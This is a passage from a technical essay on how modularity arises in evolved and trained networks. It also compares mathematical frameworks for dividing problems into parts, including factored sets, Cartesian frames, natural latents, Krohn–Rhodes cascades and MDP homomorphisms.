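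Clune and colleagues mapped the best networks they could find at each level of connection cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks throughout, including many with high connection costs and little modularity, so selection for accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer modules. However, the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular. Adding selection for low connection cost may have improved accuracy because a network with fewer connections has fewer parameters for evolution to tune.

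Modularity and accuracy were also high when Clune and colleagues placed the inputs at random, and when they penalized the number of connections instead of their length. This suggests that the length penalty did not separate left from right simply by joining neighbouring pixels. The researchers also gave networks a task that requires information from every pixel, deciding whether any four were on. Penalizing connections increased modularity here too, though to a lower level than on the divisible task. Among networks generated at random, without regard to accuracy, those with low penalties also tended to be modular. Part of a high $Q$ can therefore come from the connection penalty rather than from the problem.

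The two-weight example suggests how connection penalties and changing goals might work together. If each non-zero weight is penalized, two solutions to the first goal tie for the lowest penalty, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Only $(1,0)$ also satisfies the second goal, so the penalty removes one connection and the change of goal determines which. In experiments by Clune and colleagues, penalizing connections while alternating goals produced more modularity than penalizing connections alone. They suggest that the penalty may create the first modules, which selection for adaptability can then strengthen.

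### Mutations that leave zeros alone

The way mutations work may matter as much as what selection favours. *Mutation-rules and the evolution of Modularity* (2013), from Alon's group, compares two rules for how a mutation changes the strength of an interaction. The sum rule adds a random number to the strength, and the product rule multiplies the strength by a random number. Suppose an interaction has strength 0.01. Adding a number between $-0.5$ and 0.5 will probably make it much stronger, whereas multiplying it by a number between 0.5 and 1.5 can't take it above 0.015. Under the product rule, an interaction of exactly zero stays at zero.

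Weak interactions therefore tend to stay weak, so networks become sparse. An abstract of the same work, *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, reports that when particular groups of inputs affect particular groups of outputs, the product rule produces modules and the sum rule doesn't. It also argues that multiplication models biological mutations better than addition does. If so, some simulations may have failed to evolve modules because their mutations kept restoring useless connections.

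### Trade-offs that push parts into roles

Wentworth has since proposed that the trade-off between two jobs can itself cause specialisation, even without changing goals or a penalty on wiring. Suppose a plant has two identical parts, and each can produce both structural support $x$ and energy $y$. If the limit on each part is $x^2+y^2=1$, a part that does both jobs equally produces about 0.71 of each, so the plant gets 1.41 of each. If the parts specialise, the plant gets only 1 of each. But if the limit is $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}=1$, a part that does both jobs equally produces only 0.25 of each, so the plant gets 0.5 of each from two such parts and 1 of each from two specialists.

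In the first case, mixing the jobs is better, and any two parts that differ can gain by becoming more alike. In the second, small differences between the parts tend to grow until each does one job. Wentworth's example of the first is grass, whose blades both hold themselves up and collect light. His example of the second is trees, which have separate wood and leaves. He expects the process that separates the jobs in trees to give parts of a neural network distinct roles too.

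The argument explains why there might be few intermediate forms, but so far it predicts little. Wentworth infers the shape of the trade-off from the outcome, reasoning that the trade-off for trees must favour specialists because trees have them. A test would have to measure the trade-off first and then check whether specialised roles appear. Specialised parts also need not be modules, since two groups of units could have entirely different jobs and still exchange signals constantly.

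An earlier argument, from Wentworth's *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), is about how easily selection finds a design. A *broad* optimum is one where small changes to the parameters do little harm, and a search is more likely to come across it. Changes inside a module often leave its output to the other modules intact, so modular designs should have broad optima. He supports this with a calculation for two parameters that uses the determinant of the second derivatives of performance $f$,

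$$f_{11}f_{22}-f_{12}^2,$$

where $f_{12}$ measures how strongly the parameters interact. Interaction lowers the determinant, and he concludes that the peak is broadest when interaction is small.

But a smaller determinant means a broader peak. If both direct curvatures have size 1, an interaction of 0.8 lowers the determinant from 1 to 0.36, and the region where performance stays within a given distance of the best grows by two thirds, because a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in the other. The calculation therefore counts against a link between modularity and broad peaks, and the case for that link has to rest on the first argument, about changes that stay inside a module. The camp group reported that its early experiments with the eight-pixel task seemed to support the link. Wentworth knew of no general theorem about when selection produces modules.

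### Altenberg's objection

None of these proposals explains what modules are good for. The usual answer is that they let evolution improve one thing without damaging another. Altenberg (2005), in *Modularity in Evolution*, argues that this benefit depends on mutations producing variation in the directions selection favors, not on modularity as such.

If an animal would run faster with longer hind legs and one gene lengthens both, a single mutation is an improvement. If a separate gene controls each leg, the first mutation makes the animal limp, and selection removes it before the other gene can mutate to match. The animal with separate genes is more modular but worse at adapting. It would adapt better only if selection favoured a change in one leg alone. Altenberg accepts that modularity can make a good alignment easier to reach, but says it isn't sufficient.

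The transfer results of Clune and colleagues fit his account. Both of their goals depended on the same left and right subproblems, so the modules still matched the subproblems when the goal changed. A division helps a solver adapt only if future problems divide in the same place, so a left-right division might have been a handicap if the new goal had depended on patterns in the top and bottom halves.

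### What counts as a module

Proving a theorem about modularity requires a definition of it. The camp group first tried to define a modular change of goal. It proposed that two goals differ modularly if there are two networks, one solving each goal, whose parameters differ only in one submodule. A reader pointed out that if a task needs only a tenth of a network's parameters, the other nine tenths can stay the same whatever the goals are, so any two goals would differ modularly. The group agreed that this was a problem.

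Measuring modules in a network is no easier. $Q$ treats a network as a set of connections, but two strong connections may always cancel each other out, and a unit that never becomes active may have many connections that carry nothing. The group tried two ways of turning a trained network into a graph, one based on the size of its weights and one on how strongly its units affect each other, and found that a network could be modular by one method and not by the other. Daniel Filian, who had co-written a study reporting modular structure in trained image networks, told the group that a different measure had found no more modularity than would be expected by chance.

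The group wanted to measure how much information the parts exchange. *Mutual information*, the number of bits that two variables have in common, can overstate this because it includes information that both parts get from a shared source. Suppose a network uses separate units to count the ducks and the shadows in a picture. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts are related even if the two sets of units never exchange a signal.

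The proposed solution was to interfere with the network. We set unit $B$ to a value $b$ that the input wouldn't normally produce, written $\text{do}(b)$, and see how unit $C$ responds:

$$I(B\to C)=\sum_{b,c}P(b)\,P(c\mid \text{do}(b))\,\log_2\frac{P(c\mid \text{do}(b))}{\sum_{b'}P(b')\,P(c\mid \text{do}(b'))}.$$

If a third unit sends the same random bit to $B$ and $C$, then $B$ and $C$ have 1 bit of mutual information. But changing $B$ has no effect on $C$, so the formula gives 0. If $C$ instead copies its bit from $B$, the formula gives 1. The group had checked the measure only on a simple thought experiment, had no proof that it was the right one, and wasn't sure how to extend it to parts that span several layers.

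Even when modules are defined by function, a network can have different modules depending on whether we look at its inputs or its outputs. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call the definition of modularity an open problem. They grouped the units of image classifiers using two kinds of method, one based on the input features that units respond to and the other on how units affect the output. Methods of the same kind usually agreed with each other, but there was little agreement between the two kinds.

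### One network, many tasks

A network that has to perform many tasks can benefit from reusing its parts. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues (2019) trained one recurrent network on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give monkeys, such as looking towards a light, looking away from it, or waiting before responding. Groups of units specialised in sets of related tasks, and disabling a group mainly harmed performance on the tasks that used it. The researchers could also combine the network's instructions. They got it to look away after a delay by taking the instruction to look towards the light after a delay, subtracting the instruction to look towards it at once, and adding the instruction to look away.

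Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo (2024) found that similar tasks in such networks shared *dynamical motifs*, which are recurring patterns in how the network's activity changes over time. For instance, one motif holds a remembered direction steady, and another separates two possible decisions. After its initial training, a network could learn a new task quickly by combining motifs it already had.

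The motifs appeared in networks of several designs, but they corresponded to distinct groups of units only when the units could not have negative activity. In other networks, the same units took part in many motifs. The computation was divided in the same way whether or not the units formed distinct groups, so a search for clusters of units would have found the division in some of these networks and missed it in others.

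Simon Schug and colleagues (2024) asked when a learner must find the true parts of its tasks. In their theory, a hidden set of modules generates every task, and each task mixes a few of them. The learner sees examples from each task but not the modules. They proved that it can recover the modules, up to a linear change of coordinates, without seeing every combination, provided that each module appears in enough different mixtures and the modules don't split into groups that never mix with each other. Suppose there are four modules, and every training task mixes either the first two or the last two. The learner could then describe each pair in different coordinates, perform perfectly in training, and fail when a task mixes the second with the third.

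The theorem also assumes that the learner has the right form and is not much larger than necessary. In the experiments, networks with a modular design could find the hidden parts, but ordinary networks did not do so reliably. So a network may fail to find the parts even when the set of tasks is divisible and the training examples are suitable.

### Divisions inside large models

Language models train on an enormous mixture of tasks, and nobody chooses their internal divisions in advance. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain imaging to search 18 models for units that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of meaningless words. Disabling these units severely damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while disabling the same number of random units didn't. They also looked for units specialised in reasoning or in understanding other people, and found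 them in only some models. Language is therefore the better candidate for a convergent division, although the models have similar designs and training texts, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the total, and another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. If the estimate limits the total to between 88 and 97, only 95 fits. The division is useful because neither path has to be precise about what the other supplies. However, the researchers worked with a simplified copy of the model, and their method gave them a satisfactory explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

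Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied something like a connection cost to language models by forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. For each simple task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. The connection cost had improved accuracy in Clune's evolved networks, but among language models of the same size, sparser ones performed worse. The researchers also had difficulty keeping larger sparse models understandable. They chose the tasks by hand, so the result shows that sparse models have compact mechanisms for those tasks, not that the whole model divides up this way.

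Akarsh Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) showed that a network's behaviour can reveal little about its internal divisions. They examined small networks that draw pictures. Some had evolved on a website where visitors picked whichever images they found interesting, with no fixed target. In one that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. The researchers then trained another network to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the standard method. Its picture was nearly identical, but changing its weights distorted the image without moving any one feature cleanly. The researchers suspect that large models have the same flaw, but their evidence comes from very small networks that each produce one image.

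### From modules to problems, and back

We know the right division in the eight-pixel experiments, so they give some idea of how much we can infer about a problem from its solver. If a network has no left and right modules, we can conclude very little, since many accurate networks lacked them. Clusters aren't enough, since they also appeared on the task that doesn't divide. Units that give the exact answer to each subproblem are much better evidence. So is damage that affects one subtask and spares another, as in Yang's network.

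Even then, the division we have found may not be the only one. Children learn to add 36 and 59 by columns, carrying a one from the units to the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough total with the last digit. Both methods divide the problem exactly, but they pass different information between their parts. Neither example shows that different solvers converge on one division. Driscoll's motifs come closest to showing this, but all her networks were recurrent and learned similar tasks.

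Predicting a solver's modules from the divisions in its task also requires knowing how strongly connections are penalized, how mutation or training changes them, and which other tasks the solver will face. Without that knowledge the prediction can fail, as with the networks that play Sokoban, which hold a readable plan but have no separate part for predicting. Given what Driscoll and colleagues found, a prediction about the computation is safer than one about the units.

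## Proposals for a general mathematical language

The examples of the boat, the kitchen and the ring of computers each use their own mathematics, and a theorem about one rarely applies to another. Several researchers have proposed languages that might describe all such divisions. We can compare these languages by what counts as a part, what can pass between parts, whether the language identifies one division among the many possible, and whether it includes the effort of finding a solution.

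### Factoring a set

Just as 52 factors into 4 × 13, a pack of cards factors into suits and ranks. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) defines this kind of factoring precisely. A *partition* sorts the elements of a set into groups, as suit does with cards. A *factorisation* is a collection of partitions, each with at least two groups, such that however you pick one group from each partition, exactly one element belongs to all the groups you picked. Suit and rank form a factorisation of the pack because each pairing of a suit with a rank, such as hearts with seven, matches exactly one card.

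When the agent in the two-door tiger problem listens once, there are four possible outcomes. Call them 0 (tiger left, growl left), 1 (tiger left, growl right), 2 (tiger right, growl left) and 3 (tiger right, growl right). A set of four elements has exactly four factorisations:

| Factors | Groups | Independent at 50:50? | Independent at 70:30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole outcome | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | Only one factor | Only one factor |
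| Tiger's side, growl's side | 01 / 23 and 02 / 13 | No | No |
| Tiger's side, accuracy | 01 / 23 and 03 / 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Growl's side, accuracy | 02 / 13 and 03 / 12 | Yes | No |

A probability distribution fits a factorisation if the factors are independent. The growl is accurate 85% of the time wherever the tiger is, so its accuracy is always independent of the tiger's side. If the tiger is behind the left door with probability 0.7, a growl from the left is accurate 93% of the time and one from the right only 71%. Of the three divisions into two factors, the distribution then fits only the one into the tiger's side and the growl's accuracy.

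Garrabrant uses facts like these to infer which variables come before others. The *history* $H$ of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Garrabrant proves that the histories of two variables don't overlap exactly when the variables are independent under every distribution that makes the factors independent. Suppose the tiger's side $T$ and the accuracy $A$ are independent because their histories don't overlap. The growl's side $G$ and its accuracy together determine the tiger's side, so every factor in $H(T)$ belongs to $H(G)$ or $H(A)$. None belongs to $H(A)$, so $H(T)$ lies inside $H(G)$. We can therefore infer from probabilities alone that, in Garrabrant's terms, the tiger's side is settled no later than the growl's.

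The argument assumes that the independence isn't a numerical coincidence. At 50:50, the growl's side is also independent of the accuracy, and the same reasoning would put the growl no later than the tiger. The two independences can't both be structural, because the accuracy would then have an empty history and could never vary. So one of them must be a coincidence, and we can't tell which from the distribution.

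Factorisations of the outcomes are also fragile. A set of six elements has 61, but a set of seven has only the trivial one, so adding a single outcome can remove every nontrivial factorisation. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, avoid this by treating the outcomes as a function of a larger factored set, some of whose factors are unobserved. Their models can also represent quantities computed from others, such as the temperature of a gas, which causal graphs handle badly. They show that no graph captures exactly the independences among a list of measurements, their mean, and a noisy reading of that mean. The drawback of this flexibility is that every distribution has a model with a single factor, and may have many others.

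The factors are independent, so nothing passes between them, and variables affect one another only by sharing factors. The language also has no rewards, so it can describe a division of the world but can't express whether an agent would lose anything by acting on that division.

### Dividing an agent's options

Garrabrant's other proposal, from 2020, starts with choice. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a *Cartesian frame* as a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each state of the environment, and the resulting world in each cell. In their example, a driver picks a route, and the numbers represent worlds by how much she likes them:

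| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If she commits to avoiding the country road, the last row disappears. The driver after the commitment is an *additive subagent* of the driver before it, because she faces the same environment with fewer options.

A *multiplicative subagent* is like one member of a team, for whom the other members' choices are part of the environment. In a tiny version of the boat example, the sensor reads "left" or "right" and the engine pushes left or right. The undivided agent has four policies: push against the reading, push towards it, always push left, or always push right. We can split this agent into an estimator that turns the reading into a one-word message and a controller that turns the message into a push.

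| Estimator's message | Controller: against the message | Controller: towards the message | Controller: always left | Controller: always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reading | Against the reading | Towards the reading | Left | Right |
| The opposite | Towards the reading | Against the reading | Left | Right |
| Always "left" | Right | Left | Left | Right |
| Always "right" | Left | Right | Left | Right |

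All four policies appear in the table, so the agent loses no options in the split, and the estimator meets the definition of a multiplicative subagent. But the sensible policy appears twice. An honest estimator with a controller that pushes against the message does exactly what a lying estimator does with a controller that pushes towards it, and the frame gives no reason to prefer the honest pair.

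Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that every subagent relation consists of an additive step and a multiplicative one. This result can describe a narrow interface between an agent's sensor and its controller. An agent with three possible readings and three possible pushes has 27 policies. If the sensor can send the controller only two different messages, no policy can use all three pushes, which leaves 21. Adopting the interface therefore means committing to those 21 policies, which is the additive step, and then splitting the agent in two, which is the multiplicative step.

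Whether the six lost policies matter depends on what the agent wants and expects. Garrabrant and colleagues list probability and utility as things still to add, but they show how values can simplify a table. If someone likes apples and oranges equally, replacing each snack with its value makes the two columns identical, so they merge.

### Summaries that different agents must share

The honest message and the lying one carry the same information under different labels. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a summary is unique apart from such relabelling. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the observable world. A summary $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

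$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

The condition on the left, *mediation*, is that the parts are independent once we know the summary. The one on the right, *redundancy*, is that we can recover the summary from either part alone.

Suppose a dealer tosses a coin to choose red or black, then draws a card of that colour from each of two packs. The colour is a natural latent because either card reveals it and the cards are independent once the colour is known. The cards are also independent given both the colour and the first card's suit, but the second card doesn't reveal that suit. A summary containing no information can be recovered from either card but leaves the cards dependent.

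The main theorem is that any mediating summary determines any redundant summary. Anything you can learn from each card alone is information the cards share, and the mediator contains all the information they share. Any two natural latents therefore determine each other.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, have different concepts but make the same predictions about the two parts, and each has a summary that makes the parts independent. Alice can guarantee that her summary is computable from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The condition is necessary because Bob's summary might be $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself, so Alice's has to be computable from each alone.

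The theorem specifies what has to pass between the parts, so it fixes their interface more firmly than either of Garrabrant's languages does. But it doesn't show how to choose the parts, since Alice and Bob must already agree on how to separate $X_1$ from $X_2$.

### Approximation, and a proof that failed

Exact natural latents are rare outside card games. Wentworth and Lorell work through an approximate example, in which someone tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000 and every possible bias of the coin is equally likely. Given the bias, the batches are independent. The same face nearly always comes up more often in both batches, and a person who has seen one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then guarantees that a person who knows the bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

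Even in this example, neither the majority nor the bias is a good natural latent under the strict definition. The batches share nearly 4 bits of information, and the majority accounts for only about one of them. The bias accounts for all of them, but no finite batch is enough to determine it exactly. Rounding the bias more coarsely makes it easier to determine from a batch, but the rounded value accounts for less of the shared information.

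A looser definition lets the summary contain noise, as long as either part adds almost nothing about it once we know the other. One reader gave the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects both the fog on a mirror and the goose pimples on a person's skin. The fog and the goose pimples are independent given the temperature, and someone who has seen the mirror learns little more about the temperature from the skin, but neither reveals the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever such a "stochastic" natural latent exists, a strict one exists with a comparable error. In this example, the strict one might record only whether the room is cold enough to fog the mirror.

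*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof of the conjecture in August 2025, but one step turned out to be invalid and could not be repaired. In October, Lorell (2025) reported that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had found a mistake in a supporting theorem, and proved a substitute that uses a different measure of error. A new proof of the conjecture appeared in August 2026.

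A small error isn't always impressive, either, because it may mean only that the parts are almost independent or almost identical. Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that one can always use a blank summary, whose only error is the information the parts share, or a copy of one part, whose only error is the uncertainty that remains about that part given the other. If two parts share 0.05 bits, for example, the blank summary has an error of 0.05 bits.

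A more serious worry is that real agents never make exactly the same predictions. *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* contains a counterexample in which two agents' predictions nearly agree but their natural latents are very different. In the discussion, a reader doubted that agents trained on realistic data would differ in this way, which is an empirical question.

Most systems also need more than one summary. Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, presented in *Condensation*, is closely related to natural latents and attaches a separate summary to each group of observations. For points that form four clusters arranged in two pairs, it can have one summary for each cluster and another for each pair.

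### Why so many diagrams have boxes and wires

Wentworth's yearly research update, *The Plan* (2025), listed what natural latents still left out. Natural latents identify the information that has to pass between parts, but not a good way to represent it. They may pick out the variables that belong in a high-level law, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas, but not the law that relates them. They also provide no method for filling in plausible details around a summary.

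Nearly every technical diagram, from circuit diagrams to software dependency graphs, is a *string diagram*, a set of boxes joined by wires. Wentworth and Lorell also want to know whether all natural high-level descriptions take this form, and if so, why.

A commenter suggested that diagrams show only a few interactions because people can't follow more at a time. No textbook has a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C, because it would need countless arrows in every direction. Textbooks instead describe the simulation program that yields the number, since the program does have a tidy diagram. Simon had earlier raised the same doubt about hierarchy. Natural latents don't remove it, because they show that a summary is unique where one exists, but not that most of the world has one.

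Category theory supplies the mathematics of such diagrams. Its basic operation is composition, joining the output of one box to the input of the next. If the boxes are tasks, we would like a rule for solving that respects composition:

$$\text{solve}(A\text{ then }B)=\text{solve}(A)\text{ then }\text{solve}(B).$$

Whether the rule holds depends on what we mean by a solution. Suppose it takes 5 minutes to leave a room by the left exit and 2 by the right, and the rest of the trip takes 1 minute from the left exit and 6 from the right. The right exit is the faster way out of the room, but the whole trip takes 6 minutes by the left and 8 by the right. The rule fails if a room's solution is only the shortest time needed to leave it, but holds if the solution lists the shortest time to each exit, because the next task needs only that list. With a single exit the list has one entry, so splitting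 a trip at the only doorway still gives the best route.

Kazuki Watanabe and colleagues proved a rule of this kind in 2023 for MDPs with entrances and exits. When actions have random effects, a solution has to list every plan worth considering, along with its chance of reaching each exit and its expected reward on the way. That list can become very long, because ten choices between two options already allow 1,024 plans. An exact interface may therefore be as hard to work with as the original problem.

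### Every finite machine comes apart

In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published a theorem that seems to offer a way to divide everything into parts. A *finite automaton* is a machine with finitely many states whose next state depends on its present state and an input. They proved that a cascade of simple parts can simulate any such machine. In a cascade, each part receives the outside input and the states of the parts before it, so information flows in one direction. Each part is either a *reset*, which can only hold its value or be set to a new one, or a reversible mechanism that can't be divided further, such as a counter with a prime number of states.

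We can build a counter that cycles through 0 to 5 by combining a two-state counter that advances at every tick with a three-state counter that advances only when the two-state counter returns to zero. We can also swap their roles. Or we can let both advance at every tick with no connection between them, because the remainders after dividing a number from 0 to 5 by 2 and by 3 identify it. All three designs use the same parts but connect them differently.

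The theorem therefore doesn't single out a division even for this simple machine. It also holds for a machine whose transitions were chosen at random, so the existence of a cascade is no evidence that an environment has useful structure. The cascade also doesn't have to be simpler than the original machine. For example, the inputs of a five-state machine may in combination produce all 60 even rearrangements of its states. These rearrangements form an indivisible group, so some part of any cascade must be able to reproduce all of them, which makes that part as complicated as the whole machine.

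### When a solution carries over

A different approach is to replace a decision problem with a smaller one that has the same solution. An *MDP homomorphism* maps each state $s$ to a simplified state $f(s)$, and each action $a$ available there to a simplified action $g_s(a)$. It must preserve rewards and the total probability of reaching each simplified state $z$:

$$R(s,a)=\bar R\big(f(s),g_s(a)\big),\qquad \sum_{s':\,f(s')=z}T(s,a,s')=\bar T\big(f(s),g_s(a),z\big).$$

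Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto developed this idea for reinforcement learning in the early 2000s. They proved that an optimal policy for the small problem yields one for the large problem. In state $s$, the agent finds the best simplified action at $f(s)$ and takes any real action that maps to it. This works because both problems have the same rewards and probabilities at every step. Working backwards from the end therefore shows that each state is worth exactly as much as its simplified version.

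If an administrator has 40 identical, unconnected computers and can reboot one at each step, all that matters is how many are working and whether the administrator reboots a working or a failed one. This reduces the problem from 1.1 trillion states to 41. If the computers form a ring in which failures spread, their positions also matter. The only obvious symmetry is then rotation, which still leaves about 27 billion states.

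*Bisimulation* is a stricter version that merges states but leaves the actions alone. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both, and the same probability of moving into each group of merged states. There is a single coarsest grouping that satisfies this, so bisimulation, unlike the other languages, always selects one answer. An algorithm can find this grouping efficiently given a list of all the states, but making that list may take more computation than the agent has.

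Exact equality is also brittle. Raising one computer's failure rate from 0.1 to 0.1001 separates it from all the others. In 2004 Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup replaced equality with a distance:

$$d(s,t)=\max_a\Big[\,|R(s,a)-R(t,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(T(s,a,\cdot),T(t,a,\cdot)\big)\Big].$$

The term $W_d$ is the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one prediction into the other. The best achievable values of $s$ and $t$ differ by at most $d(s,t)$, so an agent that merges nearby states can bound the error in its estimates.

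Because the measure takes the maximum over actions, two rooms that are identical except for a trapdoor in one of them are far apart, even if no sensible agent would ever step on the trapdoor. Bisimulation preserves all the information about what might happen, which is more than an agent with one goal needs to choose its best action.

### The boat in each language

The separation of estimating from acting is a good test because we already know the answer, and homomorphisms do best on it. We can treat the agent's whole record of readings and pushes as the state of a large problem, and map each record to the estimate $\hat x$. Once the filter has settled, the expected cost of a push and the distribution of the next estimate depend on the record only through $\hat x$. The map is therefore a homomorphism, and the theorem guarantees that a controller that uses only the estimate can do as well as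 one that uses the whole record.

The smaller problem is itself a steering problem in which the state is known exactly. The estimate moves just as the boat does, except that the correction at each reading takes the place of the waves. When $a=1$, the correction has the same variance as the waves, $W$, and the only other change is a fixed extra cost of $q\Sigma$ per step. This also explains certainty equivalence, because the controller's gain does not depend on the size of the waves.

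The coarsest homomorphism discards more information than the engineers' cut. An estimate of 3 metres to the left is the mirror image of 3 metres to the right with the pushes reversed, so the agent could merge the two and keep only the distance. Bisimulation treats them as different because it doesn't allow the agent to rename its pushes.

Cartesian frames and string diagrams can both express the division, Cartesian frames as two multiplicative subagents and string diagrams as two boxes in a loop. But they can express the estimator that gives false estimates just as easily, so showing that the division doesn't worsen the agent's performance requires a separate proof.

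The estimate only partly fits the definition of a natural latent. Given the pushes, it makes past and future readings independent, so it mediates between them, but the future readings don't reveal it. With all variances equal to 1 and the engine off, the error in guessing the estimate from an endless series of later readings would still have a standard deviation of about 1.5. The estimate does meet both conditions for the record and the next push, but only because the push is the estimate multiplied by a constant, which is Harwood's trivial case of copying one of the parts. Nothing requires a belief state, which has to be computable from the past, to be revealed by the future as well.

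If we round everything to finitely many values, the factors in a factored set would be the starting position, each wave and each sensor error. If we add the controller's gain as another factor, the history of the estimation error doesn't include it, which means that steering doesn't affect how well the agent can estimate. The error is also independent of the estimate, although both depend on the same noise. That independence comes from Gaussian noise and a correctly tuned filter, so it counts as a coincidence in this language.

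A Krohn–Rhodes cascade does not separate the estimator from the controller. With the earlier gains, the agent's next estimate is about $0.146\,\hat x+0.618\,y'$. Even after rounding, a larger old estimate never leads to a smaller new one, so no sequence of readings can permute the estimates in a cycle. The cascade therefore needs only resets. It splits the stored estimate into bits and has no separate component for the controller, because the controller stores nothing.

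| Language | A part is | What passes between parts | Selects one division? | Counts effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factored sets | An independent factor | Nothing | Sometimes, given probabilities | No |
| Cartesian frames | A set of options | The other part's choices | No | No |
| Natural latents | A piece of the observable world | The shared summary | Selects the summary, not the pieces | No |
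| String diagrams | A task or process | Whatever a wire carries, such as an estimate or a price | No | No |
| Krohn–Rhodes cascades | A reset or an indivisible reversible mechanism | The states of earlier parts | No | Only by counting parts |
| Homomorphisms and bisimulation | A map and a smaller problem | The simplified state | Yes, for the coarsest bisimulation | Only by counting states |

The last column is the most serious gap. Simon's clicking safe and a silent one have the same combinations, factored into the same ten dials, but only the clicking safe is easy to open. This is because of what the burglar can learn from a partial solution, which isn't a property of the set of combinations. Planning width measures this kind of effort, but it is tied to a particular kind of search, as is the score that Correa and colleagues use for subgoals. A general language would need some description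 of the solver to count effort, which would make it harder to claim that the divisions it selects depend only on the problem.
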